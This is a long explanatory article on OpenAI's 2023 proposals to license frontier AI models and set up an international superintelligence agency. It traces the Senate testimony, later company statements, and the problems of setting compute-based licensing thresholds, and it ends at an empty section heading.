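# OpenAI's 2023 proposals for licensing frontier AI models and creating an international agency for superintelligence

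## What OpenAI proposed in 2023 and in which documents

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, testified before a US Senate subcommittee and asked the government to consider licensing the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. Six days later he and two colleagues, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, published a post on superintelligence, by which they meant future AI systems far more capable than human-level ones. They wrote that the world would probably need an international authority for superintelligence, something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons.

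Both proposals applied only above a threshold. OpenAI wanted the licensing system to exempt small companies, independent researchers and freely shared models. There was disagreement from the first day over whether such rules would burden the leading companies or newcomers more. Several people at the hearing, including Altman, warned that heavy regulation can keep small competitors out.

### The company and the hearing

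Altman and others founded OpenAI in San Francisco in 2015 with the stated purpose of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI systems generally smarter than humans, benefits all of humanity. Altman (2023), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, described an unusual structure in which a nonprofit controlled a for-profit subsidiary and binding caps limited what investors and employees could earn from it. Microsoft supplied capital and supercomputers, and in January 2023 it announced a further investment of several billion dollars. By Altman's account, Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board.

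OpenAI had become famous through ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022. An Associated Press report that Fortune (2023) carried on the day of the hearing described ChatGPT as a free tool that gave convincingly human-like answers. ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program that learns statistical patterns from enormous amounts of text and builds an answer by predicting one word after another. OpenAI's most advanced model was GPT-4, released in March 2023. Paying subscribers could use it in ChatGPT, and other companies could build products on it through an API, a connection that sends requests to the model on OpenAI's computers and returns the results. A model's weights are the numbers that it acquires in training and that determine how it behaves. Altman told the senators that OpenAI shared the weights of its most powerful models with nobody except Microsoft.

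The Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law held the hearing, and the official record is the committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024). The chair, Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, began by playing an opening statement written by ChatGPT and spoken by software that had cloned his voice from his floor speeches. He called the hearing the first in a series intended to write the rules of AI. He argued for acting early because he thought Congress had faced the same choice with social media and failed. Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, said they could not have held such a hearing a year earlier, because the technology had not yet reached the public.

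Altman testified with two other witnesses. Christina Montgomery of IBM wanted rules for particular uses of AI rather than for the technology itself. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University, had recently moved from criticising the technology to working on policy. Richard Durbin, who chaired the full Judiciary Committee, said he could not recall large companies pleading with senators to regulate them before.

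### Licences, registration and other terms

Altman used several legal and technical terms without defining them. A licence is permission that a company must get before it does something, and that an authority can refuse or later withdraw. Registration only requires the company to notify the authority, not to wait for its consent. A licensing law therefore lets a government stop a model before anyone builds or releases it, whereas a government with only a register needs some other legal ground to intervene.

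A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time, as GPT-4 was in the spring of 2023. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, or floating-point operations (FLOP), used to train a model. Frontier models require an enormous number, and Altman told the subcommittee that few companies would have the resources to train them. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run without going through the developer; in 2023 most people, including Altman, called such models open source. An independent audit is a check of whether the developer has complied with the rules, done by experts from outside both the developer and the regulator.

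### Four documents

The earliest document is Altman's written testimony for the 16 May hearing. OpenAI's website dates it 22 June, but that is the date of his later answers to senators, and the testimony's footnotes cite web pages accessed on 14 and 15 May. His spoken testimony consists of a short opening statement and his replies to questions over nearly three hours.

In OpenAI's post *Governance of superintelligence*, published on 22 May 2023, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever proposed an international inspectorate, coordination among the leading developers, and technical research on making a superintelligence safe. The developers could coordinate either inside a joint project that major governments would set up or by agreeing to limit how fast AI capability grew each year.

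On 22 June, Altman (2023) answered written follow-up questions from four senators in *Questions for the Record*. Much of the document concerns copyright, children and liability. The passage on licensing is identical in his answers to Durbin and to John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana.

No element of the proposals has the same form in all four documents:

| Document | Licence | Agency | Threshold | Tests | Audits | Exemptions | International body |
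|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, written testimony for 16 May | "Licensing or registration", for the government to consider | None | A "crucial threshold of capabilities" | Internal and external tests before release; published results | "External validation mechanisms", still to be developed | None beyond the threshold | "Potential intergovernmental oversight mechanisms", to be examined |
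| Altman's spoken testimony of 16 May, in the Senate Judiciary Committee record | Yes, and revocable | A new one, in replies only | Capability by preference; compute as the easier option | Specific tests before deployment | Required, by independent experts | Lighter rules for small companies, researchers and open source | The IAEA as a precedent |
| OpenAI, post of 22 May | Only as a burden to spare models below the threshold | No national agency; countries could apply the regime first | Capability, or resources such as compute | Tests of compliance with safety standards | The international authority could require them | Companies and open-source projects below the threshold | "Something like an IAEA" |
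| Altman, written answers of 22 June | Support for developing "registration, disclosure, and licensing" | None | Future "most highly capable" models; definition open | Risk assessments that licensees "could be required" to perform | None | No undue burden on smaller firms; method open | None |

### How firmly OpenAI asked

In the written testimony, Altman wrote that the government "should consider" combining licensing or registration requirements for developing and releasing models above the threshold with incentives for full compliance. Because he wrote "or", Congress could have met this request with a registration law that only required developers to give notice. He also suggested that the government facilitate "multi-stakeholder processes", in which a broad range of experts and organisations would write and update the safety standards. He did not ask for a new agency in this document.

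In his opening statement, Altman said that the government "might consider" licensing and testing requirements. He left out registration and weakened "should" to "might". He was condensing a long document into a few minutes of speech, so the weaker wording may be accidental, and little can be concluded from it.

Altman made his stronger statements under questioning. Lindsey Graham, the full committee's senior Republican, pointed out that nobody can simply build a nuclear power plant, and asked whether AI tools should need a licence too. "Yes. We've been calling for this," Altman replied. Graham then proposed an agency nimbler and smarter than Congress, and Altman said OpenAI would be enthusiastic about it. Marcus had already told Durbin that the United States probably needed a Cabinet-level organisation for AI.

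Altman put the idea in his own words only when Senator Kennedy, who had just demanded specifics, asked each witness for two or three rules they would make as king or queen for a day. Altman said he "would form a new agency" that would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could take the licence away. He also proposed safety tests that a model must pass before deployment, and independent audits. His answer is the most definite proposal in the four documents, but it was a spoken reply to a hypothetical question.

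At the hearing, Marcus suggested a global agency to Durbin, and Altman asked to add his support, citing the IAEA as evidence that countries had done something similar before. When Graham raised the problem of China shortly afterwards, Altman said that it did not necessarily have to be a world organisation, as long as some set of standards or controls had global effect.

In the post six days later, the three authors wrote that "we are likely to eventually need" something like an IAEA. In the same sentence they wrote, without "likely", that any effort above a certain threshold "will need to be subject to an international authority". They described the route to that authority only loosely. As a first step, companies could voluntarily adopt parts of what it might one day require, and individual countries could follow. They mentioned licences once, in the passage on exemptions, listing them with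 audits among the "burdensome mechanisms" that should not apply to models below the threshold.

The two proposals also concerned slightly different systems. Altman told Mazie Hirono, a Democratic senator from Hawaii, that he wanted licensing more for the approach to AGI than for what models could do at the time. The post concerns systems "dramatically more capable than even AGI". In it, OpenAI said it was conceivable that AI would exceed expert skill in most domains within ten years, and described the risks of existing systems as comparable to those of other internet technologies.

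Altman did not repeat his call for a new agency in his written answers of 22 June, although two senators' questions gave him natural openings to do so. Kennedy had asked what Congress should consider most important in drafting AI laws, and Durbin had asked which guardrails or regulations Altman supported. Altman wrote that OpenAI supported the development of registration, disclosure and licensing requirements for future generations of the most capable models. "Support" is a firmer word than "consider", but OpenAI mostly left the content of the requirements to others. Altman listed how to define the models and how to protect smaller firms as open questions. He did not retract anything he had said in May, but none of his written submissions to the Senate contained a request for a new agency.

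### Forerunners in 2015 and February 2023

Parts of these proposals were older than ChatGPT. In *Machine intelligence, part 1* (2015), Altman, then president of the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", a line that Blumenthal read back to him at the hearing. *Machine intelligence, part 2* came out in the first week of March 2015, judging by Dataconomy's *Y Combinator's Sam Altman Jumps on AI Regulation Bandwagon* (2015). In it, Altman wrote that the US government and all others "should regulate" the development of such intelligence. "We'd need a new agency to do this", he added, because the United States had "broken all trust with the tech community", a reason he did not give at the hearing. He wanted companies to show regulators their current capabilities periodically, and he suggested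 safeguards such as computers without network connections and outside reviews of some code, but he did not propose a licence. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published on 24 February 2023, proposed neither a licence nor an agency. It called it "important" that developers like OpenAI submit to independent audits before releasing new systems. It was more tentative about earlier intervention, saying that "at some point, it may be important" to get independent review before training starts, and for the most advanced developers to agree to limit the growth of the compute they use for new models. OpenAI also thought that major governments should have "insight" into training runs above a certain scale, which is closer to registration than to licensing. The post of 22 May returned to the idea of a limit on growth, but applied it to the capability of AI systems instead of compute.

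## A national agency that could grant and withdraw licences

OpenAI never set out its licensing scheme in one place. Parts of it appear in Altman's written testimony, his replies to senators on 16 May and a few statements from the next two months. Together they describe an agency that would decide whether a developer may build a very capable model and whether it may release it, and that could later withdraw permission. The evidence for some of these steps is a single sentence. The evidence for the power to put a company out of business is Altman's agreement with a senator, who repeatedly interrupted him during the exchange.

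### Who would apply, and for what

Altman told Kennedy that the agency should license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee record, which could mean a company, a training project or a finished model. In his written answers of 22 June, he named air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking as industries where licences are common, but regulators in those industries license different things. A banking regulator licenses the bank, while a nuclear regulator licenses each plant. A company licence would let OpenAI train one model after another as long as it kept to the rules, whereas a model licence would require it to apply again for every new system. When Jon Ossoff, a Democratic senator from Georgia, asked what a law should cover, Altman spoke of models and systems, which suggests he meant a licence for each model, but he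 never said so outright.

The licences proposed in both the written testimony and the opening statement would cover "development and release". For a release licence, the developer could test the finished model and show the agency the results. A development licence would have to come before training, when there is no model to test. The agency could examine only the applicant's plans, such as how much compute it intends to use, how well it protects its computers against theft, and what it will do if the model turns out more capable than expected.

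Altman explained why he cared about the earlier stage when Hawley asked about an open letter calling for a six-month halt to training systems beyond GPT-4. He rejected a pause of fixed length and instead stressed audits, red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and safety standards "that a model needs to pass before training". He said OpenAI saw no reason at the time to fear that training its next model would itself create something dangerous, but that this might happen. If it did, a licence that applied only at release would come too late.

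A capability threshold is hard to apply to a development licence, because developers learn what a model can do only after training it. Altman's wording of 22 June avoids this problem by relying on a forecast. It covers models likely to prove more capable than those "previously shown to be safe". A developer would therefore compare its planned model with existing ones and apply for a licence if it expected the new model to surpass them. The threshold would rise whenever a more capable model was accepted as safe. Altman did not say who would judge whether the earlier model was safe, and a developer could hardly be left to judge that for itself.

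Marcus proposed a different licence, modelled partly on the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must approve new medicines before companies can sell them in the United States. A developer would have to make a safety case, an argument that the benefits outweigh the harms, and qualified outsiders would review it. He was content for research to go on but worried about companies releasing systems to 100 million people without outside review, so his licence would apply at release, whereas Altman's would apply before training as well. The senators did not press either man on this difference.

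Montgomery disputed that government should license models at all and wanted rules for uses of AI instead. Hirono replied that the same tool can write a joke or help someone commit election fraud, so a law that lists uses is hard to apply to a system with no fixed use. That is the main argument for licensing general-purpose models. Its weakness is that a model can pass every test and still do harm in a particular job. Montgomery gave the example of a company that discriminates in granting credit because it relied too heavily on an AI tool, and she pointed out that such a company is already responsible under the law.

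### Keeping and losing a licence

Licence holders would have continuing duties, since Altman wanted the agency to "ensure compliance with safety standards" as well as grant licences. In his June answers, he said the law could, for example, require them to assess risks before each deployment and to adopt state-of-the-art security and deployment safeguards. His written testimony also included publishing test results. Ossoff asked whether the law should forbid a dangerous capability itself or only its use, and Altman said both. A licence holder could then break the rules by offering a model with a forbidden capability, even if nobody had used it to do harm.

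Graham was the first to raise the power to withdraw a licence. He listed three established ways of protecting consumers from a product: statutes, lawsuits and agencies. His example of an agency was the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses nuclear plants and governs how companies build them. He then proposed an agency that could take a licence away, and suggested that the prospect of being put out of business would encourage a company to behave. Altman agreed, saying, "Clearly, that should be part of what an agency can do."

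Graham's threat works only if the licence covers the whole company, or if the agency can stop all of a company's models at once. If each model had its own licence, OpenAI could lose one product and stay in business. OpenAI could also obey a withdrawal order overnight by switching off access to a model such as GPT-4, but it would still hold the trained weights. The agency would need to decide whether the company had to delete them, lock them away or merely stop selling access. With an open-weight model, copies already downloaded by others would stay in use. Marcus wanted the agency to have authority to "call things back" after release, but neither he nor Altman described how a recall of software would work.

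Altman did not explain the "incentives for full compliance" in his written testimony, and neither did OpenAI in its other Senate submissions. Fear of losing a licence is already an incentive, so he presumably meant something more, or was thinking of a registration system, in which a developer has less to lose. Possible incentives include fines, preference in government contracts, and protection from some lawsuits for developers that follow the rules. Legal protection, which OpenAI did not propose, would change the scheme most, because it would make a licence commercially valuable and weaken the courts as a second check on developers.

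### Whose agency?

Altman agreed with several senators that the country needed an agency, but the senators did not all describe the same one. Peter Welch, a Democrat from Vermont, had come to believe that Congress could not keep up with technology. The year before, in the House of Representatives, he had introduced a bill for a digital commission, which he compared with those Congress created to control the railroads and Wall Street. He wanted it to cover social media as well as AI, protect privacy and intellectual property, and counter bias and disinformation. Altman wanted licensing as AI approached AGI, and he had agreed with Hirono that labelling AI images did not require it. When she asked whether he imagined something like the Federal Trade Commission or the Federal Communications Commission, he did not choose between them.

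Welch asked the witnesses what could go wrong with an agency. Altman first said it could slow American industry until China or another country moved ahead. He and Marcus also warned that it could harm small competitors, and Montgomery feared that a debate about agencies would distract from holding companies responsible for present harms. Welch then returned to Graham's comparison with nuclear reactors, which nobody builds without a licence, and said AI systems should likewise require a licence and independent testing. Altman called it "a great analogy". Taken literally, Welch's rule would cover every AI system. Altman had argued against such a broad rule for much of the morning, so he was more likely endorsing only the comparison.

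The nuclear comparison fits the two-part licence. American nuclear law has traditionally required one permit to build a reactor and a second to operate it, which resembles requiring permission to develop a model and then to release it. The comparison is weaker on what the regulator can know. Engineers can calculate much of a reactor's behaviour from its design, but Marcus told the senators that even the makers of current AI systems do not entirely understand how they work. That lack of understanding would most affect an agency that had to approve training runs in advance.

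Montgomery told Graham that she did not think the country needed a new agency, because existing regulators could act in their own fields. Chris Coons, a Democrat from Delaware, objected that those regulators lacked money and legal powers, and she agreed. Later Cory Booker, a Democrat from New Jersey, pointed out that several federal agencies oversee cars, and she accepted that Congress might need something specific for AI too. By the end no witness flatly opposed a new agency. But Altman was less attached to the idea than his early answers suggest. In one of his last replies he told Booker that start-ups and researchers needed room "whatever new agencies may or may not happen".

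### Who would write the standards

Altman suggested that "multi-stakeholder processes" settle the details of the safety requirements, including disclosure practices and methods of outside validation, for every system that needed a licence or registration. He wrote that AI changes quickly and the rules would have to change with it, so he did not want Congress to fix them in law.

Altman's answers at the hearing were less tidy. He told Kennedy that if he were ruler, he would create the safety standards himself, and he told Ossoff that lawmakers should decide which capabilities bring a model under the licensing system. Altman never combined the three answers, but they are compatible if Congress chooses the dangerous capabilities, the expert process works out how to test for them, and the agency applies the tests to each applicant.

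There is a good case for keeping the details out of the statute. A test that Congress wrote into law in 2023 would have suited that year's models, and Durbin observed at the hearing that the Senate exists to slow things down. Federal bodies already work with industry on voluntary guidance, such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework, which Altman praised in his June answers. Companies can ignore voluntary guidance they dislike, but they would have to meet a licensing standard to sell their main product, so everyone involved would have a reason to fight over the wording. Altman did not say who would choose the participants, how they would settle disagreements or whether the agency would have to adopt what they wrote. The companies that build frontier models know most about testing them, and it would be hard to write the standards without them.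 For this reason, Marcus wanted independent scientists to take part alongside government and companies of all sizes.

### The statements of June and July 2023

OpenAI returned to licensing several times that summer, in more careful language than Altman had used on camera. It first did so in response to a consultation by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a federal agency that had asked in April how to hold AI developers accountable. OpenAI submitted its *Comment on NTIA AI Accountability Policy* (2023) on 12 June, basing its answers on the safety practices it already applied and those it planned for future services. According to Search Engine Journal, the comment raised the possibility that future foundation models (general-purpose models that developers can adapt to many tasks) with significant risks would need registration and licensing.

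Ten days later, Altman gave senators written answers, which the official printed record reproduces from page 95. He put registration, disclosure and licensing in that order, and said disclosure would let policymakers see what developers were doing at the frontier and so help them design effective rules. That reads like a plan to gather information first and license later, although he set no timetable. He also warned that a government collecting such information must keep it secure. A licensing agency would hold a file for every applicant describing how to build the most capable models, and those files would be worth stealing.

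Bloomberg Law's *Internal Policy Memo Shows How OpenAI Is Willing to Be Regulated* (2023) described an internal document that a reporter obtained in July. It listed policy commitments that OpenAI had drafted after Altman and other technology executives met White House officials on 4 May. The memo supported government licences for anyone who wanted to develop advanced AI, and suggested that OpenAI might reveal more about the data behind its image generators. ExecutiveGov's *Investigations Reveal OpenAI Supports Licenses for Advanced AI Tech Development* quoted the key sentence, which committed the company to "support development of licensing requirements" for future generations of the most capable foundation models. Altman had used almost the same words in his answers to senators. The memo is evidence against the suspicion that OpenAI asked for licences only in public, since it planned to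 make the same commitment elsewhere. But it does not make the commitment any more precise, because a company can support the development of requirements without accepting any particular one.

The most developed argument came that same month in *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper by Markus Anderljung, Joslyn Barnhart, Anton Korinek and colleagues (2023), some of whom worked at OpenAI. It argued that frontier models are hard to regulate because dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, developers cannot reliably prevent misuse once a model is in use, and capabilities spread quickly from one developer to others. It proposed three building blocks for regulation: a process for setting safety standards, registration and reporting so that regulators can see what developers are doing, and some means of making developers comply.

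Licensing belongs to the last of these blocks, and the paper presents it as one option among several. A government could instead give a supervisory authority the power to enforce the standards without requiring permission in advance. Anderljung and colleagues thought licences were justified only for the riskiest activities, where other kinds of regulation looked inadequate, and they worried that requiring licences for the models available at the time might overburden developers. The paper is much less definite than Altman's answer to Kennedy and close to his written submissions, which also include a standards process, registration, and licences for future models. It also makes an argument that Altman only hinted at, that a regulator who waits for evidence of harm may act too late if capabilities surprise their own developers and then spread beyond recall.

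### What OpenAI left open

Altman's submissions to the Senate contained no draft statute, and he did not mention a budget or say whether the agency would stand alone or sit inside an existing department. Congress could fund the agency from taxes or by charging applicants, but a fee that OpenAI could easily afford might deter a start-up. Kennedy asked Altman whether he would be qualified to run the system himself. Altman said he loved his current job and offered to send recommendations, which would have let the head of a prospective licence holder suggest who should lead the agency.

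He set no deadlines either. Without one, the agency could block a model by never reaching a decision, but a deadline of a few weeks might force it to approve a model it did not understand. The only sanction he discussed was loss of the licence, which would not deter a company that never applied for one. To act against a developer that trained a model without permission, the agency would need fines or court orders, and some way of discovering the training run. Appeals are the smallest of these gaps, because federal law already allows companies to challenge agency decisions in court. Congress would still have to decide whether a developer could keep a model running during an appeal, which matters a great deal if the agency has just declared the model dangerous.

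A witness answering questions in seven-minute rounds could not fairly be expected to cover all of this. OpenAI had no such limit in its written documents, but it invited policymakers to work out the design together and did not propose one itself.

### Expertise, lawsuits and enforcement

Blumenthal, who had spent most of his career in law enforcement, including 20 years as attorney general of Connecticut, doubted that creating a new agency would achieve much by itself. He told the witnesses that Congress could create ten of them, but without money and, above all, scientific expertise, "you guys will run circles around them". He thought there were five failures for every success in government regulation, and he included the FDA and the IAEA among the agencies that had sometimes failed. Altman did not respond to the point because Blumenthal immediately asked him about privacy.

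Testimony elsewhere in the hearing partly answered Blumenthal's objection. Marcus argued that AI needs a dedicated agency because the subject moves too fast for agencies that attend to it part of the time, and he wanted enforcement staff who could inspect models and their data and run tests. Altman would have let independent auditors do some of the technical work. He also told Booker that one advantage of having few frontier developers is that the government has fewer companies to watch closely. An agency with a handful of licence holders needs far fewer experts than the FDA. But those experts would have to understand systems that their own developers do not fully understand, and the auditors might well come from the same small community as the developers. Blumenthal's objection is the most serious that senators raised, because a licence reassures the public without protecting it if the people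 who issue it cannot judge the application.

Hawley preferred lawsuits to a new agency. He said that industries usually end up controlling the agencies that supervise them, and asked, "why don't we just let people sue you?" He proposed a federal right for anyone harmed by generative AI to sue, alone or as part of a group, and gave the examples of people who had received false medical or election information. Altman asked whether people could already sue, and agreed that clearer laws would be good. Marcus thought that litigation would be too slow, since a case can take a decade, and that existing law had gaps. It was unclear, for instance, how a court would deal with billions of pieces of misinformation rather than one false statement. Hawley answered that the threat of lawsuits is powerful in itself, and asked how IBM would like to face a claim for $100 billion.

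Durbin followed this up in writing, and Altman replied that responsibility should be divided among AI companies, the businesses that build on their models, and users, according to what each controls. He wrote that overly strict liability would lead companies to censor their products, while overly loose liability would let them profit at society's expense. A court should consider, for example, whether the developer had built reasonable safeguards and whether the user had worked around them. This principle is sensible, but it gives a developer a ready defence whenever a user has broken the terms of service.

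Lawsuits have an advantage over licences because they do not require officials to know in advance which tests matter, and they put pressure on the company, which knows its product best. They work well when an identifiable person has been harmed and can show the cause, but poorly for catastrophes, because a company cannot pay more than it owns and a verdict does not reverse a large loss of life. Altman wanted licences for future systems that could pose catastrophic dangers, while Hawley's examples concerned chatbots already in use, so the two proposals compete less than the exchange suggested. Marcus said that he did not want to rule out litigation.

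Three weeks after the hearing, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, objected to licensing of any kind. In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023), they argued that governments could not limit capable models to a few developers. The cost of building a model of a given ability keeps falling, so the number of developers an agency would have to police keeps growing. They thought that if licensing did concentrate AI in a few companies, it would make the world less secure, because a flaw in one widely used model would affect many products at once. They preferred to strengthen the targets of attacks, such as software and online platforms.

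A supporter of OpenAI's proposal can answer that it covered only the frontier. Falling costs let many developers match last year's frontier models, but few have the resources to build the newest ones. A licence would then delay the spread of a dangerous capability without preventing it. OpenAI's later statements support both sides. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, conceded that advanced capabilities "will not remain confined to a few frontier laboratories". He also cited Brockman's idea of a "defenders window", a limited period in which the newest AI can help secure critical systems before attackers have anything comparable. On that view, a delay is worthwhile if defenders use it. Narayanan and Kapoor were right that a licence cannot contain a capability permanently, but their argument is weaker against a licence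 meant to check a model before its first release.

### OpenAI's position in 2025 and 2026

Altman next testified to Congress on 8 May 2025, at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing that Fortune (2025) described as focused on beating China in AI. The chair, Ted Cruz, a Republican from Texas, asked how harmful it would be to adopt a "heavy-handed prior approval" process for AI like the European Union's. "I think that would be disastrous," Altman replied, according to Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2025). Tech Brew (2025) contrasted this with his endorsement of licensing two years earlier. Cruz's question was loaded, and minutes later Altman told Brian Schatz, a Democrat from Hawaii, that self-regulation was not enough and that "some policy is good". But a licence is a form of prior approval, and Altman did not defend even a light one. He now preferred that the industry develop standards that government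 might later adopt.

By 2026 the US government exercised some control over model releases without a licensing law. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval* reported that OpenAI had limited a new model to a small group of partners at the government's request, with officials approving access customer by customer. In his post of 9 September 2026, Lehane asked Congress for mandatory safety rules based on capability, including independent assessments and incident reports, and for shared standards on when development should slow or stop. He did not ask for developers to be licensed or for a new agency to license them, but he endorsed a California bill that would require AI auditors to register.

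## Where the line would be drawn: computing power or capability

Ossoff told Altman that any law would have to define what it regulated, and asked him to "take a stab at it". Altman offered two ways of deciding which systems needed a licence. The easiest, he said, would be to set a compute threshold and license every model trained with more. He was not sure this was the best way, and he expected the threshold to move up or down, falling as researchers discovered more efficient algorithms. He preferred a list of capabilities, which he thought would be harder to write but more accurate. Congress would choose the capabilities, and a model that had them would need a licence.

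Ossoff asked for the list of capabilities. Altman wanted to send his office a considered answer, but Ossoff reminded him that he was giving an opinion, not making law. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee record, Altman then suggested the ability to influence what people do or believe through persuasion or manipulation, and the ability to help create novel biological agents. "Things like that," he added. He did not name an amount of compute in this answer or in his written testimony.

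Altman presented compute and capability as alternatives, but OpenAI already used compute to predict capability. He told Kennedy in June that a safety board gave extra scrutiny to models likely to have much greater and more novel capabilities than those OpenAI had already deployed, often because the company had trained them with far more compute. Models with familiar technical features did not go to the board, although they might still undergo other tests. In its post of 22 May, OpenAI wrote that tracking compute and energy use "could go a long way" towards making an international inspectorate workable.

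### Counting the operations

Developers can estimate training compute before they start, with a short formula:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters (the model's weights) and D is the number of tokens (words and word fragments) in the training text. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters then takes about four more operations per parameter.

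GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens. At about six FLOP per parameter per token, its training took about 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP. Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model that Meta released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. By the same estimate, its training took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 120 times as much.

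For models that use only some of their parameters at a time, the formula should count only the parameters in use. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion for any one token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP with the smaller parameter count and 6.0 × 10²⁵ with the larger one, which is eighteen times too high. These results fall on either side of 10²⁵, so a law with a threshold there would have to specify which parameters to count.

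OpenAI published neither number for GPT-4. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the compute behind notable models, estimates from indirect evidence that training it took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. An outsider can also estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the length of the training run. Heim and Koessler (2024) calculated in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one Nvidia A100 chip running at its full rated speed performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week. 25,000 such chips would need about 21 weeks to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, and longer in practice, because chips in large clusters do not run at full speed. A company that rents out the chips can check such a figure without seeing the model or its training data.

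The US government adopted a compute threshold five months after the hearing. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set it at 10²⁶ operations, about five times Epoch's estimate for GPT-4. Developers planning to cross it had to notify the government, report how they protected the model's weights, and share their red-teaming results. The order therefore required registration but not a license. President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act uses a lower threshold of 10²⁵ operations.

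### How a fixed line goes out of date

Better algorithms let a developer reach the same ability with less compute. If algorithms become r times as efficient every year, a model that took 10²⁶ FLOP in 2023 takes 10²⁶ divided by r³ three years later. Small differences in r matter a great deal:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | 5.6 × 10²⁵ | 3.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
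| 3 times | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²³ |

If the compute needed to reach a given capability fell by a factor of three each year, a developer could match the 2023 model in 2026 with about as much compute as DeepSeek-V3 needed. If it fell by a factor of six each year, the developer would need only about one and a half times as much compute as GPT-3 did.

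Nobody knows the rate precisely. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) compared models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, a gain of 2.8 times a year. The 95 per cent confidence interval was five to 14 months, or 5.3 to 1.8 times a year, so six times a year is just outside it. The paper measured how well models predict text, and the compute needed for a dangerous skill could fall faster or slower than that. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) found that much of the gain comes from methods that help large models far more than small ones, so it is doubtful that a single rate applies to all developers.

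Comparing GPT-4 with DeepSeek-V3 gives a rough check on these estimates. OpenAI reported in March 2023 that GPT-4 answered 86.4 per cent of questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. DeepSeek reported 88.5 per cent for V3 21 months later, with about a sixth of the compute that Epoch attributes to GPT-4. This implies an efficiency gain of slightly under three times a year, which fits the middle of the estimates, though it is only one comparison, on a test whose questions had long been public.

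Altman's solution was to lower the line as algorithms improved, but this conflicts with his wish to spare start-ups. Heim and Koessler estimated that renting the chips for 10²⁶ operations would cost about $70 million at an optimistic price, not counting staff and experiments. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the compute for an equally capable model would cost $2.6 million three years later. Heim and Koessler also cited a doubling every 2.1 years in the computing power that a dollar buys, which would bring the cost down to about $1 million. At that price, companies small enough to be the start-ups Altman wanted to leave alone could build the model, and they would need a licence unless the line stayed where it was.

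Altman said the line could also go up, but gave no reason why it should. Heim and Koessler gave several reasons for raising it. Regulators might learn that models just above the line are harmless, society might get better at coping with such models, or so many developers might cross the line that an agency could no longer supervise them all. The computing power used in the largest training runs had grown about fourfold a year, so a fixed line would cover more models over time. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gave a median forecast of 81 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the end of 2028.

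To keep licensing only the frontier, a regulator would have to raise the computing-power threshold about fourfold a year, while tracking a fixed level of danger might mean cutting it to a third each year. After three years, the two thresholds would differ by a factor of about 1,700. Altman's remark that the number "could go up or down" left this choice open. The agency can raise the threshold if former frontier models turn out to be safe, but if they turn out to be dangerous, raising it would release them from licensing just as they became cheap to build.

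### Distillation, fine-tuning and computing at the time of use

Developers can also make a model more capable without adding much training compute. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on a larger model's answers, which gives it some of the larger model's skill without repeating the larger model's training. In January 2025, DeepSeek released small open-weight models that it had trained on about 800,000 examples, most of them produced with its much larger reasoning model R1. By DeepSeek's account, one with 32 billion parameters scored higher than OpenAI's o1-mini on several mathematics and programming tests. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) identified distillation as a way for developers to stay below a compute threshold. A regulator could add the large model's compute to the small model's total, but the small model's developer may have bought the answers from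 another company and not know how much compute was used to produce them.

Fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples, raises a similar problem. Heim and Koessler wrote that it usually takes around 1 per cent of the compute of the main training run. They cited estimates that fine-tuning and other improvements made after that run can improve a model as much as using 5 to 20 times more training compute would. But they advised regulators to count only the main run, because many companies fine-tune the same model repeatedly and measuring every version would be impractical. They suggested setting the threshold lower, perhaps by a factor of ten, to allow for later improvements.

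Computing at the time of use, or inference, is harder to allow for. A model can write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, or produce many answers and choose the best. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warned that these methods might make a model below a training threshold as powerful as models above it. The gains tend to level off, though, and a model of GPT-4's ability might make poor use of 100,000 times more inference. A law that counted inference would have to classify a model by how people use it, so the same model could be above the line for one customer and below it for another. A company that runs its own model can limit how much computing each customer buys, but it can't limit how much inference people run once they have downloaded an open-weight model.

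### The dispute over compute thresholds

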